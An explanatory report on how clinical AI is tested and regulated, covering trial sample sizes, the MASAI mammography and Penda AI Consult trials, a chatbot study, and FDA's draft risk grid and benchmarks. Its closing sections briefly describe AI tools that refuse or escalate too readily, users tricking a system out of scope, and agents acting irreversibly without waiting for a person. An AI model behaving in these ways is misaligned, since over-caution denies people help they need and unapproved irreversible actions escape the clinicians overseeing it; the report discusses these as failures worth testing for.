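Some makers claim only that their tool does as well as current care while saving money or staff time. A non-inferiority trial can test this claim by checking whether the tool is worse than current care by more than a margin researchers set in advance. But a poorly run trial can let a bad tool pass. For example, if doctors ignore the tool, their patients will do about as well as those receiving current care, and the tool will look harmless. Care could also get gradually worse if each new tool only has to be nearly as good as the last, much as with the chain of predicates behind the metal-on-metal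 hip.

### How many patients?

Measuring accuracy takes the fewest patients. Suppose researchers expect the pneumonia tool to have 90% sensitivity and want to estimate it to within 5 percentage points, with 95% confidence. The number of people with pneumonia they need is:

1.96² × 0.9 × 0.1 ÷ 0.05² ≈ 139

If 5% of patients have pneumonia, estimating the AI's sensitivity to within 5 percentage points would require testing about 2,800 people, or 70 days of X-rays in a department that takes 40 a day. Halving the margin of error to 2.5 points would quadruple the number. Estimating sensitivity to within 5 points in a group that makes up a tenth of patients would require about 28,000 people, unless the researchers recruited extra members of that group.

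Measuring deaths takes far more. Suppose 10% of patients die under current care, and researchers want to know whether a tool reduces this to 9%. They accept a 5% risk of finding a difference when there is none, and want 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the reduction if it is real. Each arm of the trial then needs:

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.10 × 0.90 + 0.09 × 0.91) ÷ 0.01² ≈ 13,500 patients

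CAST got a clear answer with far fewer patients because the harm was so large. A trial needs only about 360 patients per arm to detect a difference between rates of 3.0% and 7.7%. Halving the difference roughly quadruples the number of patients needed, so trials can detect large harms much more easily than modest benefits.

Non-inferiority trials aren't necessarily smaller. With 10% mortality and a margin of 1 percentage point, each arm needs about 14,100 patients. A 2-point margin cuts this to about 3,500, but means accepting that the tool might raise mortality to almost 12%.

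A trial that randomises whole groups, such as hospitals, needs more patients than one that randomises individuals. Patients in the same group tend to have similar outcomes, so each one provides less new information. The intra-cluster correlation measures how much of the variation in outcomes comes from differences between groups. With groups of 100 and a correlation of 0.01, researchers multiply the sample by 1 + 99 × 0.01 = 1.99. The mortality trial would then need about 27,000 patients, or roughly 270 groups, in each arm.

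Recruiting more patients at each hospital reduces the number of hospitals needed only up to a point. With 1,000 patients per hospital, the trial would still need about 150 hospitals per arm, and it would need at least 135 however many patients each hospital recruited. A stepped-wedge trial may need fewer hospitals, because each hospital also serves as its own comparison.

Even a fall from 10% to 9% is optimistic for many diagnostic tools. The pneumonia tool prevented one death per 2,500 people X-rayed. If 2% of those people would otherwise die, mortality falls from 2.00% to 1.96%, and a trial would need about 1.9 million patients per arm to detect that difference. This is why Ferrante di Ruffano and colleagues say that trials of tests often have to be several orders of magnitude larger than trials of treatments.

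A trial needs fewer patients if it randomises only those for whom the new and old tests disagree, since the choice of test can't change care for the others. *Sample size recalculation based on the overall success rate* examines trials of this kind. If the tests disagree for one patient in ten, the average benefit per randomised patient is ten times as large, and the trial needs to randomise roughly a hundredth as many. However, every patient must have both tests, and an ethics committee might not allow researchers to knowingly hide some results that contradict the doctor.

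### Are such trials too slow for software?

Fosset, Pensier and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical predictive artificial intelligence evaluation*, argue that conventional trials are poorly suited to clinical AI. A trial often takes several years from design to publication, and by then the company may have replaced the model. Medicine can also change during a trial. In 2016, new international guidelines redefined sepsis, so a trial running at the time could have ended with a different definition from the one it started with. That would be a serious problem if the trial counted sepsis cases, but much less of one if it counted deaths.

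Routine records can make a large trial much faster. Chen and colleagues took their main results from the hospital's records. At their pace of 10,000 visits a month, one hospital would see the 27,000 patients needed for the individually randomised mortality trial in under three months, although that number assumes 10% mortality, which few outpatient clinics have. Hospital records cover prescriptions and tests well but often contain little about pain or daily life, and Chen and colleagues could count only return visits to the same hospital.

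Fosset and colleagues also recommend adaptive trials, which researchers can change partway through under rules they set beforehand. In an adaptive platform trial, researchers can add and drop treatments under a single protocol, so they can test a new version of a model as a new arm. For example, if a sepsis model becomes unreliable for patients over 70, the researchers can switch off its alerts for that group, correct the model, test it silently for a week and then turn the alerts back on.

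A platform trial needs fewer patients mainly because the versions being tested share a comparison group. Testing three versions at once would take about 54,000 patients, compared with 81,000 in three separate trials. Sharing the group doesn't make a small effect easier to detect. If version 2 replaces version 1 halfway through, each has only half the patients, and researchers can pool the results only by assuming that both versions work about equally well. Using the same version throughout the trial avoids this, but the result may be out of date sooner.

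Using an intermediate endpoint, such as whether doctors give the right treatment, reduces the size of a trial the most. The pneumonia tool raised the share of pneumonias that doctors diagnosed from 80% to 88%. A trial needs about 330 patients with pneumonia per arm to detect that increase, or 6,500 people X-rayed, instead of 1.9 million. Staub and colleagues accept changes in treatment as an endpoint if researchers state in advance which changes should help patients and why. They prefer randomised trials to the more common studies in which doctors write down a plan before and after seeing a test result. Doctors may be careless about the first plan because they know they can revise it.

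An intermediate endpoint is only as good as the evidence linking it to patients' health, and the evidence for suppressing extra heartbeats had looked good to many doctors. Relying on one is easiest to justify where a mistake would do little harm. Fosset and colleagues would let low-risk tools skip the trial and go straight to monitored use if their performance is stable and they have already been tested on outside data. That might suit a program that removes noise from scans, but not a new sepsis alarm, because a missed case can kill and false alarms take staff away from other patients.

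## What have trials found that laboratory tests missed?

Fosset and colleagues observe that models with good test scores have rarely improved patients' outcomes when researchers tried them in live care. But published trials have had mixed results. In Sweden, radiologists working with AI found more breast cancers while reading fewer scans. In Kenya, clinicians with an AI assistant wrote better treatment plans, but their patients did not clearly do better. In Britain, people who asked a chatbot about an illness did no better than people who looked it up some other way.

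### MASAI: more cancers found with less reading

Sweden invites women to have a mammogram every 18 months to two years, and two radiologists normally read each one. The Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence (MASAI) trial tested whether software could safely replace most of the second readings. According to The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening*, researchers randomly assigned 53,043 women to AI-supported screening and 52,872 to standard double reading between April 2021 and December 2022.

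The software scored each mammogram from 1 to 10 for cancer risk. One radiologist read each mammogram that scored 1 to 9, and two read each one that scored 10, according to AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*. Radiologists still decided which women to call back.

The researchers first checked whether the new arrangement was safe. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* reports that among the first 80,033 women, radiologists found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.1 without it, and that 1.5% of women in each group had a false alarm. In the full trial, the difference in cancers found was larger, and radiologists in the AI group had 44% less reading to do. The last analysis, *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, counted cancers that appeared between screenings, known as interval cancers.

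| | With AI | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The interval-cancer rates work out to about 82 women in the AI group and 93 in the other group. This difference could easily be chance, though AusDoc's headline treats it as a 12% cut. According to epocrates' *AI-assisted mammography matches standard double reading in major screening trial* (2026), the result is compatible with anything from 35% fewer interval cancers to 18% more. The trial was designed to show non-inferiority, and it did, because an 18% increase was within the margin the researchers had set.

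It is harder to tell how much the extra cancers found at screening matter. The AI group had about 75 more of them, but only about 11 fewer interval cancers. Some of the remaining 64 or so would have been found at a later screening, and some might never have caused illness. An expert panel, in *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, considers the extra cancers a real benefit because most were small and invasive and had not spread to the lymph nodes. That is plausible, but some small invasive cancers never cause symptoms. The higher sensitivity doesn't show that finding the extra cancers helped patients, because every cancer found at screening raises sensitivity, even one that would never have caused illness. Sensitivity would have risen to about 78% even if the number of interval cancers had not changed.

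MASAI is the closest clinical AI has come to a phase 3 success. This large randomised trial took place in an ordinary screening programme and measured an outcome closer to patients' health than accuracy on stored scans, though it did not measure deaths. The saving in work also depends on double reading being the usual practice, but in the United States one radiologist usually reads each mammogram.

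The trial used version 1.7.0 of ScreenPoint Medical's Transpara, according to *Large Mammography Study Suggests Adjunctive AI May Have an Impact* (Hall, 2026). That version is now at least five and a half years old. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* compared it with version 2.1 on past Norwegian mammograms. The newer version gave its top score to 93.5% of the cancers that radiologists had found at screening, up from 87.1%. Among women who later developed interval cancers, it gave the top score to 44.5%, compared with 45.0% for the old version. The update therefore improved the software mainly on cancers that radiologists were already finding.

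### AI Consult: how Penda changed the tool before it helped

Penda Health runs 16 clinics in and around Nairobi. Most of its patients see a clinical officer, who has three years of medical training and a year of supervised practice. Penda's AI Consult tool sends the officer's notes to OpenAI's language model GPT-4o, which checks them for mistakes. The officer then sees a green, yellow or red signal. A red signal opens a warning that the officer must acknowledge before continuing but can reject.

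*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes how much Penda had to change the tool. In the first version, from February 2024, officers had to press a button to get advice. They used the tool in only about 60% of visits and often ignored correct advice. Penda rebuilt it to run automatically. Staff first tried having it check the notes when a patient left for the pharmacy or laboratory, but by then the officer had usually explained the plan and found it awkward to take back. They moved the check to the moment an officer finished filling in a part of the record. They also reduced the number of red warnings about missing medical history, because officers were getting too many.

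More problems appeared after half the officers began using the new version in January 2025. By watching officers work, Penda found that the tool slowed down when many people used it at once. Engineers cut the average response time to under three seconds. At first, 35% to 40% of visits also ended with a red warning unresolved. The share was about the same for the other officers, for whom the tool ran in shadow mode, generating warnings they could not see.

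Penda then appointed a respected colleague in each clinic to coach the others, and showed officers how their record on red warnings compared with their peers'. The share of visits that ended with a red warning fell to 20% among officers with the tool and stayed at about 40% among those without it.

### Did the patients do better?

The 2025 study covered nearly 40,000 visits in 15 clinics. Penda randomly chose which officers in each clinic got the tool. A panel of 108 doctors then rated the records of 5,666 visits without knowing which officers had used it.

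| Type of error | Reduction in the first month | Reduction after coaching began |
|---|---|---|
| Taking the patient's history | 16.7% | 31.8% |
| Choosing tests | 13.8% | 10.3% |
| Diagnosis | 6.4% | 16.0% |
| Treatment | 4.3% | 12.7% |

In the first month, AI Consult's reductions in diagnosis and treatment errors were small enough to be due to chance. After coaching began, the tool prevented one treatment error for every 14 visits. If researchers had stopped the study after a month, they would probably have concluded that the tool didn't improve treatment.

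However, the doctors judged only what officers had written. Officers with the tool wrote longer notes, about 600 characters compared with 490 by the end, so some of the improvement may have been in the notes rather than the care. Two doctors rating the same visit also agreed only moderately often on whether it contained an error. OpenAI funded the study, employed several of the researchers and took part in the analysis.

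Penda also phoned patients eight days after their visit. Of those whose officers had the tool, 3.8% were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the others. The difference could be due to chance, and Penda got no answer from about 60% of patients.

Two deaths during the study show why it matters whether clinicians see a warning. An infant with low oxygen died early in the rollout, when red warnings were not reliably visible. AI Consult had recommended giving oxygen, but it is unclear whether the officer saw the warnings. A young adult with chest pain died in the comparison group. The tool had produced several red warnings for this patient, but the officer could not see them.

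Researchers mostly from outside Penda then tested whether almost the same tool improved patients' health. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports their trial, which ran in all 16 clinics from April to July 2025. PATH (2025), the health nonprofit that sponsored it, called it a "Phase 3" trial. The researchers randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without AI Consult and enrolled 9,691 of their patients. The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included coming back with the same symptoms, needing unplanned hospital care, or being harmed by a mistake such as a missed diagnosis. The doctors who judged each case did not know which group the patient was in.

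Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients in the AI group (2.2%) and 94 of 4,654 in the group without it (2.0%). The raw rate was slightly lower without AI, but the mix of clinics differed between the groups. One clinic, for example, had 1,088 patients in the AI group and 401 in the other. After adjusting for the clinic and the officer, the researchers estimated that the tool prevented five failures per 1,000 patients. The plausible range was from 13 fewer failures to one more, so the trial did not show a benefit, but it did not rule out a modest one.

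The trial was too small to reliably detect the fall in treatment failures it estimated, from 2% to roughly 1.5%. It was designed to detect a fall from 2% to 1%, which is a large effect to expect from advice that officers can ignore. Detecting the smaller fall would take about 32,000 patients on the same assumptions. The researchers say a trial would need more than 100,000 patients to detect modest changes in deaths and hospital admissions.

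Officers with AI Consult again produced better records, and experts who reviewed 2,000 visits were more likely to find their diagnoses and treatment plans appropriate. The University of Birmingham used this secondary result as its headline, *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial*. But there was no clear difference in how well officers prescribed antibiotics for fever or treated high blood pressure, although few patients were in these groups. Spending on antibiotics was about 15 US cents lower per patient, and running the language model cost four cents.

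Several factors may explain why better plans didn't clearly lead to healthier patients. About 98% of patients in the comparison group had no treatment failure, which left little to improve. In 1,000 visits with a red warning, officers fully followed the advice only 20% of the time and ignored it 23% of the time. The trial also did not include the extra incentives to use the tool that Penda had offered earlier. It began four days after the previous study ended, so some officers in the comparison group may already have learned from AI Consult.

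Two weeks may also be too short to detect some harms. Michigan Public (2026) describes a Penda clinical officer who heard a whoosh in an infant's chest and credits AI Consult with helping her recognise a possible heart defect, which a specialist confirmed. Missing the defect might not have counted as a treatment failure within 14 days, even if it had harmed the child years later.

The trial used the May 2025 release of GPT-4o, which OpenAI first launched in May 2024. It is the newest model in any of these studies but is well behind current ones. A better model would presumably make fewer mistakes, but experts considered 92% of the advice behind red warnings safe and appropriate, and 4% unsafe or inappropriate. Getting officers to act on good advice would probably help more than improving the model.

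### Chatbots alone and with people

Bean, Payne and colleagues, in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (2026), tested chatbots with no clinician involved. Doctors wrote ten scenarios, such as one in which a student develops a sudden, severe headache at the cinema. The researchers asked 1,298 British adults to imagine being the patient, name conditions that might explain the symptoms, and choose one of five actions, from looking after themselves to calling an ambulance. They randomly assigned each person to use one of three chatbots or to join a comparison group that could use any method they would normally use at home. Most of the comparison group searched the internet or relied on what they knew.

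The researchers also gave the full scenarios directly to the models.

| | Models alone | People using the models |
|---|---|---|
| Named a relevant condition | 94.9% | Less than 34.5% |
| Chose the right action | 56.3% | Less than 44.2% |

The comparison group chose the right action about as often as the chatbot users, but its odds of naming a relevant condition were 76% higher.

In the transcripts, the chatbots mentioned a relevant condition in about 69% of conversations, compared with 95% when they were tested alone. One reason was that people left out information. In 16 of 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the first message did not contain enough detail to identify the condition. The chatbots also gave inconsistent advice. When two people described the symptoms of a bleed around the brain in very similar words, a chatbot told one to seek emergency care and the other to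 lie down in a dark room.

Even when a chatbot mentioned the right condition, people often left it out of their answer. The chatbots suggested 2.2 conditions per conversation on average, and only about a third of these were correct. People were barely better than chance at picking the right one.

Tests without human participants did not predict these results. The models usually passed medical exam questions about the same conditions, and in several cases a model scored above 80% on the questions while fewer than 20% of its users got the scenario right. When the researchers had another language model play the patient, the simulated patients named a relevant condition 61% of the time, far more often than real people did. The simulated patients' results also did not indicate which scenarios real people would find hard.

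The University of Oxford, which led the study, compared testing chatbots on real users with requiring clinical trials for new medicines, in a statement quoted in mivision's *AI health chatbots risky* (2026). By that analogy, this study was an early trial, because none of the participants were ill and they earned £2.25 whatever they answered. Someone with a frightening headache might describe it more carefully or less carefully than they did.

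The three models, GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+, came out in spring 2024, and the researchers collected their data that autumn. Newer chatbots may do better, especially if they ask more questions before answering. Bean and colleagues think it is unclear whether chatbots that score higher on medical tests will also help real users more, and their results give little reason to assume they will.

### Google's eye screening in Thailand

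Google's system for detecting diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina, the same task as IDx-DR, is the best-known case of a laboratory success that struggled in clinics. It was more than 90% accurate in tests and already had a CE mark. Thai nurses had been photographing patients' eyes and emailing the pictures to specialists, often in batches covering several weeks, then waiting another week or two for an answer. The software could in principle produce a result within minutes.

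For *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*, Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020) watched nurses use a deep learning system in 11 clinics and interviewed them. Their study, which was not randomised, examined how the system fitted into the clinics' work. Nurses were screening dozens of patients an hour, often in poor light. The system rejected more than a fifth of their photographs because it was designed not to judge poor images. Patients whose photographs were rejected had to see a specialist at another clinic on another day, even when the nurse could see no sign of disease. Several clinics also had slow internet connections, and at one, nurses screened only ten people in the first two hours. According to NZ Optics' *Adding a human perspective to AI*, some nurses discouraged patients from taking part.

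Rejecting poor images keeps measured accuracy high but leaves some patients without a result. Suppose a system rejects a fifth of photographs and has 90% sensitivity on the rest. If disease is equally common in both groups, the system correctly flags only 72% of the people who have it. Most of the others had their photographs rejected and depend on a second appointment to be diagnosed.

Later deployments went better. *Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning* tested the system on 7,651 patients in Thailand's national screening programme. The system was right 94.7% of the time, compared with 93.5% for retina specialists, and missed fewer cases. A commentary on that study, *Artificial Intelligence Deployment Diabetic Retinopathy*, describes continuing trouble with patient records, internet connections and cameras.

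Google's software has screened the eyes of more than 600,000 people in India. Brant, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Performance of a Deep Learning Diabetic Retinopathy Algorithm in India*, checked a random sample of 4,537 and found a sensitivity of 97.0% and a specificity of 96.4% for severe disease. The software graded the severe cases it underrated as moderate disease, not as healthy. Several of the researchers worked for Google, and the study again measured accuracy, not how many people kept their sight. The underlying design dates from about 2016, when Google published the first version of the system. The problems in the Thai clinics were specific to how and where nurses used it, and were at least partly fixable.

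### What researchers are testing now

*The Clinical Trial Pipeline Reveals the Next Wave of Artificial Intelligence* (Rokach, 2026) found 8,532 AI studies in ClinicalTrials.gov up to April 2026. Language models did most of the sorting, so the count is approximate. Some of the studies test something else and use AI only to analyse the data.

About 30% of the studies are randomised. Researchers are testing AI on past data in 38% and running it silently in another 21%, so in most of the studies the AI can't affect anyone's care. Only 9% involve AI that recommends treatments. The number of studies of AI that works with clinical text grew sevenfold between 2018 and 2025, faster than any other kind.

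Rokach counted 184 studies of AI that can change treatment without a person approving each decision. Two thirds involve controlling blood sugar. One of the others is testing software that adjusts anaesthetic doses during surgical abortions without an anaesthetist making the decisions.

Most of the studies are small, with a median of 193 participants. A randomised trial of that size could reliably detect a fall in the death rate from 25% to 10%, but hardly anything smaller. Africa, South America and South Asia together host under 5% of the studies whose location is known, and infectious diseases account for 1.5%. The Penda trial is therefore unusual in both location and size.

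Universities, hospitals and other non-commercial bodies sponsor 83% of the studies. Abulibdeh and colleagues found almost only company-sponsored trials, so this figure supports the suspicion that they missed many other trials behind FDA-authorised devices. It may also mean that researchers are mostly testing AI that nobody sells yet.

### Which stage would have caught each failure?

Most of the failures in Thailand, Kenya and Britain could have come to light earlier, at different stages of testing.

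| Failure | Earliest stage likely to reveal it |
|---|---|
| Google's system rejected a fifth of Thai photographs | Test on past data |
| Slow connections held up screening in Thailand | Shadow deployment |
| AI Consult slowed down when many officers used it | Shadow deployment in every clinic at once |
| Officers left red warnings unresolved | Supervised use by a few clinicians |
| People left out symptoms or overlooked a correct suggestion | Supervised use by members of the public |
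| Better treatment plans did not clearly improve patients' health | Large comparative trial |

Thai nurses were already taking photographs before Google's software arrived, so Google could have tested the software on those photographs first. But that test would have revealed the problem only if the researchers had counted the unusable photographs, which accuracy studies often exclude.

A small pilot would probably have missed AI Consult's slowness, because a few officers would not have overloaded it. Running it silently in all the clinics would have revealed the delay before any patient's care depended on the tool.

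Shadow deployment doesn't work for a chatbot that talks to patients. What people type next depends on what the chatbot just told them, so researchers can't hide its answers and still see how the conversation would have gone. Since simulated patients were a poor substitute, developers have to go from tests on stored questions to tests with real people, starting with people who aren't ill.

Tests on old mammograms could show how well the software ranked them, but only a comparative trial such as MASAI could show whether one radiologist working with the software would miss cancers that two would have found.

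As with drugs, rare harms from clinical AI may appear only after the trial. Agweyu and colleagues found no serious harm caused by AI Consult among 4,693 patients, but the true rate could still be about one in 1,600. Penda's clinics handle 400,000 visits a year, so a harm that common would affect about 250 patients each year.

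## Should a general-purpose medical AI be approved like a product or licensed like a doctor?

A regulator approves a medical product for a stated use and judges the evidence against that use. IDx-DR, for example, answers one question about photographs of the retina, so a trial of 900 people could measure how often it was right. The language model behind Penda's AI Consult can respond to almost any medical question, and its answer may depend on how someone words the question.

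Testing every use separately would take a very large number of patients. Measuring the pneumonia tool's sensitivity would take about 139 people with pneumonia, so doing the same for 500 conditions would take nearly 70,000 people. Checking whether the model did as well for children, or for people who describe their symptoms badly, would take more. According to MedTech Dive, the FDA accepts that the range of possible inputs and outputs may be too large to test.

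Medical schools and licensing boards can't test everything a doctor needs to know, so they examine a sample of a student's knowledge, then have new doctors treat patients under supervision. Some researchers want to license general-purpose medical AI in much the same way. The FDA is considering a compromise that would keep regulating these systems under device law but assess them with methods borrowed from medical training.

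### UpDoc and the limits of the existing route

According to the law firm McGuireWoods, the company UpDoc announced in June 2026 that FDA had cleared its software, which helps adults with type 2 diabetes adjust their insulin. UpDoc called it the first medical software to use patient-facing large language models.

A clinician sets the treatment plan, including the type of insulin, the starting and maximum doses, the blood sugar target and the rules for changing the dose. The patient then reports blood sugar readings, meals, doses and symptoms by voice, chat or keypad, and the software calculates the next dose from the plan. By default it can't change a dose by more than 20%, so a patient on 20 units could go up to 24 at most in one step. If the patient reports a symptom that the plan doesn't cover, the app locks and gives an instruction to seek medical attention.

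FDA's *510(k) Premarket Notification* database lists UpDoc under number K253281 as a "Calculator, Drug Dose". FDA received the application on 29 September 2025 and cleared the product 85 days later, on 23 December. The predicate was d-Nav, an insulin calculator whose users typed in their readings. In the documents that FDA (2025) published with the clearance, the company says it did no clinical testing. It tested the software, its security, and whether patients and clinicians could use it safely.

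Neither those documents nor FDA's *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary* mentions a language model. They describe a "Conversation Service" that collects data and a separate "Clinical Service". After UpDoc's announcement, a spokesperson for FDA's parent department told MedTech Dive that the agency had not yet authorised any device enabled by generative AI, which appears to contradict the company. Both statements could be true if FDA counts only devices in which the generative model performs the medical task, but FDA has not explained the difference.

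Innolitics' *First FDA-Cleared AI Agent and LLM Enabled Device Confirmed* points to UpDoc's patent, in which a language model conducts the conversation and a fixed algorithm sets the dose. According to FDA's summary, any update the company makes under its authorised plan must keep the dosing rules deterministic, so that the same inputs always produce the same dose.

The clearance is therefore weak evidence that 510(k) can handle a model that makes medical decisions. UpDoc fit the 510(k) route because a clinician and a fixed set of rules had already made those decisions. But if the software recorded a dangerously low reading of 50 as 150 during the conversation, it might still raise a dose that it should lower. FDA's public documents don't report how often the software makes such errors.

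A company could build a broader assistant from many narrow functions like this one, each with its own intended use and evidence. But the company would have to anticipate every use, and a general model is attractive mainly because it can respond to problems nobody listed.

### How licensing would work

In November 2025, Bressman and colleagues proposed licensing medical AI. Bergman, Wachter and Emanuel set out a licensing framework in the journal *JAMA* in May 2026. Both proposals are modelled on how doctors earn and keep the right to practise, with examinations, supervised practice, a limited scope, renewal and discipline.

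Suppose a company wants a licence for an AI assistant for primary care. The assistant would first take an examination covering common primary care problems and the emergencies that can resemble them. If it passed, a few clinics would use it under supervision, with a clinician checking every recommendation before a patient acted on it. The checks could become less frequent as its record grew.

The licence would then define what the assistant may do. It might let the assistant adjust blood pressure drugs but not prescribe opioids or treat infants, much as state laws limit what some nurses may do without a doctor. The company would have to renew the licence periodically by showing that the assistant was still competent. A board would investigate complaints and could narrow, suspend or withdraw the licence.

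A doctor's licence covers conditions the doctor was never examined on. Licensing a medical AI would likewise let it handle an unusual combination of illnesses without a separate application. But the licensing board would have to infer from a sample of cases that the AI was competent in the others.

RAPS's *Experts propose new framework for overseeing genAI* describes a related plan to certify clinical generative AI. The FDA could run the scheme, or a new national board with public and private members could certify products and withdraw certification from those that fell short.

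### Where the comparison with doctors is weakest

Medical examinations don't test abilities that almost every candidate has. A student who can calculate a child's dose will nearly always notice that a recorded weight of 700 kilograms must be a mistake, and will give the same answer if the examiner rewords the question. An AI system may do neither. The Toronto kidney model performed no better than chance because its images came in a different file format, a problem that no examiner of doctors would think to test for. In the British chatbot trial, models that usually passed exam questions about a condition did not help people recognise it.

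Supporters of licensing can answer that AI needs its own examination, and that supervised practice is meant to find what an examination misses. Supervision is a good way to find common failures, but it can easily miss rare ones. If an assistant gives a dangerous answer once in 1,000 conversations, 500 supervised conversations have only a 39% chance of including one. Raising that chance to 95% would take about 3,000 conversations, and the supervisor would still have to recognise the error. With the same error rate, an assistant used for all of Penda's 400,000 visits a year would give about 400 dangerous answers.

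Another objection is that one model can repeat the same mistake with all its patients. Suppose one doctor in 20 wrongly believes that a certain drug is safe in pregnancy. Among 1,000 clinics with one doctor each, about 50 would give the wrong advice. If all 1,000 relied on one model with a one-in-20 chance of having learned the same error, either all of them would give the wrong advice or none would. The average harm is the same, but if the model had learned the error, it would affect 1,000 clinics instead of about 50. A patient who wanted a second opinion might get it from the same model.

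A shared error is easier to correct, however. The company can fix one model for every clinic at once, whereas finding and retraining 50 mistaken doctors is hard. But someone has to notice the error first, and thalidomide showed that a widely used product can cause injuries for a long time before anyone connects them with it.

Discipline is harder to transfer from doctors to software. A doctor who might lose a licence has a strong reason to be careful, but software has no career to protect. The penalty has to fall on the company, the hospital that set up the system or the clinician who supervised it, and a licensing law would have to divide responsibility among them. A board might also hesitate to suspend an assistant that thousands of clinics depended on, because they would all lose it on the same day, whereas suspending one doctor disrupts care for far fewer people.

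It is also unclear who would issue the licence. In the United States, states license doctors and the federal government regulates devices. State licensing could leave a company with 50 different sets of rules for the same software, and an assistant that was legally a device might need both a state licence and FDA authorisation. Utah has already used state authority for pilots of AI prescribing, described in a later section. A national board would avoid conflicting rules, but a national licence would probably need an act of Congress, and someone would still have to settle how the board's powers fitted with FDA's.

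### FDA's compromise

On 18 August 2026 the FDA published a discussion paper on generative AI devices. The paper has 30 pages and 26 questions for the public, according to *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), a detailed account by Innolitics, a consultancy that helps companies obtain FDA clearance. Innolitics lists Bergman, Wachter and Emanuel's framework among the works the paper cites.

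FDA's web page *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, which introduces the paper, says the paper is neither draft nor final guidance and changes no policy. The paper also does not tell companies what evidence to submit or address whether FDA would need new legal powers to do what it describes.

The paper's approach to assessment comes from medicine. Crowell & Moring's *FDA Seeks Input for Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026) compares the two premarket steps to board examinations and supervised practice.

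| For a doctor | For a generative AI device |
|---|---|
| Board examinations | Benchmarking, a set of tests outside patient care |
| Supervised practice | Clinical confirmation, in real or realistic use |
| Periodic re-evaluation | Repeat benchmarking and other monitoring after sale |
| Licence to practise | No equivalent; FDA would still authorise a device for an intended use |

The last row shows the main difference from the licensing proposals. Under FDA's approach, 510(k), De Novo and premarket approval would remain, and a company would still have to define its product's intended use. It would use the competency tests to show that the product does what the company claims. This avoids the need for a new board, but it doesn't solve the existing problem of defining an intended use for a truly general assistant.

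Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) warns that formal policy could be months or years away. FDA published its first discussion paper on AI devices in general in 2019, an action plan in 2021, and the main guidance documents years later.

### The risk grid

FDA would decide how much evidence to require partly by placing each function of a device on a grid. One axis describes what the function does and how independently it acts. Functions at the lowest level provide information without directing anyone, such as a score for the risk of a future heart attack. Those at the next level tell someone what to do, such as seek emergency care. Those at the third level act under a clinician's supervision, and those at the highest level act alone. The other axis measures how serious the harm could be if someone relied on a wrong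 output, from limited to severe.

In one of the paper's examples, software that prescribes antibiotics on its own for confirmed strep throat is at the far end of the activity axis but fairly low on the consequence axis. In another, software that starts clot-dissolving treatment for a stroke on its own is equally independent but much higher on the consequence axis, because the treatment could kill the patient if bleeding caused the stroke.

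Giving information can also be risky. According to Innolitics, the paper places advice on using hydrocortisone for poison ivy low on the grid and advice on whether to go to an emergency department with chest pain high on it.

A product's placement depends on which mistake FDA considers. Most wrong prescriptions for strep throat would do little damage, but a penicillin prescription could kill a patient with a severe allergy to it. A company that considers only typical mistakes will place its product lower than one that considers the worst plausible mistake. Neither axis measures the number of users, so a mistake that reaches a million people is placed the same as one that reaches a hundred.

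A function could also move up the grid if its users are less able to recognise a wrong answer. Patients may be less able to do so than clinicians, and generalists less able than specialists. With software that interprets a signal or a laboratory sample, even an expert may have no way to check the result.

A chatbot might also begin a conversation by explaining what a migraine is and end it by telling the patient to stop a medicine, so FDA is considering whether to evaluate realistic conversations as a whole. According to Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026), FDA also notes that adding "talk to your doctor" may not make an instruction any less directive.

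The FDA would also count excessive caution as a failure. Suppose five of 1,000 people with headaches need emergency care. A chatbot that sends all 1,000 to hospital will never miss an emergency, but 995 people will go unnecessarily, and many may ignore its next warning.

In *Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026), a device regulation specialist compares the grid to an existing international standard that judges a device by the probability and severity of harm. The grid uses a system's independence in place of probability, because fewer people are in a position to stop an independent system's mistakes. Independence is an imperfect substitute, since an independent system that is rarely wrong could cause less harm than a supervised one that is often wrong, especially if the supervisors are too busy to check its work.

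Covington adds that the paper does not specify how much evidence each part of the grid would require, or how the grid relates to device classes I to III. Two companies could agree on a product's position on the grid and still disagree about whether the product needs a trial.

### Ten things to test before patients use it

Benchmarking would test the finished device on standard cases without involving patients' care. Innolitics lists ten elements, and a company would use the ones that suit its product's purpose and risk.

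| Group | Element | What the tests might check |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | Recognising emergencies | Does it direct people to urgent care soon enough, without sending everyone? |
| Safety | Staying within scope | Can a user trick or pressure it into other tasks? Does it refuse too often? |
| Safety | Handling uncertainty | Is it overconfident when evidence is disputed or out of date? |
| Clinical proficiency | Medical knowledge | Does it follow current guidelines and notice drug interactions? |
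| Clinical proficiency | Gathering information | Does it ask follow-up questions before settling on a diagnosis? |
| Clinical proficiency | Working with numbers | Does it adjust doses for weight and kidney function, and notice impossible values? |
| Clinical proficiency | Communication | Do users understand it, and do they trust it too much? |
| Generalisability | Reliability | Does its advice stay the same when someone repeats or rewords a question? |
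| Generalisability | Different groups | Does it work for people with different accents, dialects and reading levels? |
| Agentic ability | Planning and acting | Does it notice when a tool fails, and wait for a person before an irreversible step? |

The last element applies only to agentic systems, which carry out tasks in several steps or use other software. Several of the others, such as rewording questions and trying to trick the system, have no real counterpart in a doctor's examination. These tests partly address the objection that examinations designed for people miss the ways AI fails, although testers can check only for failures that someone has thought of.

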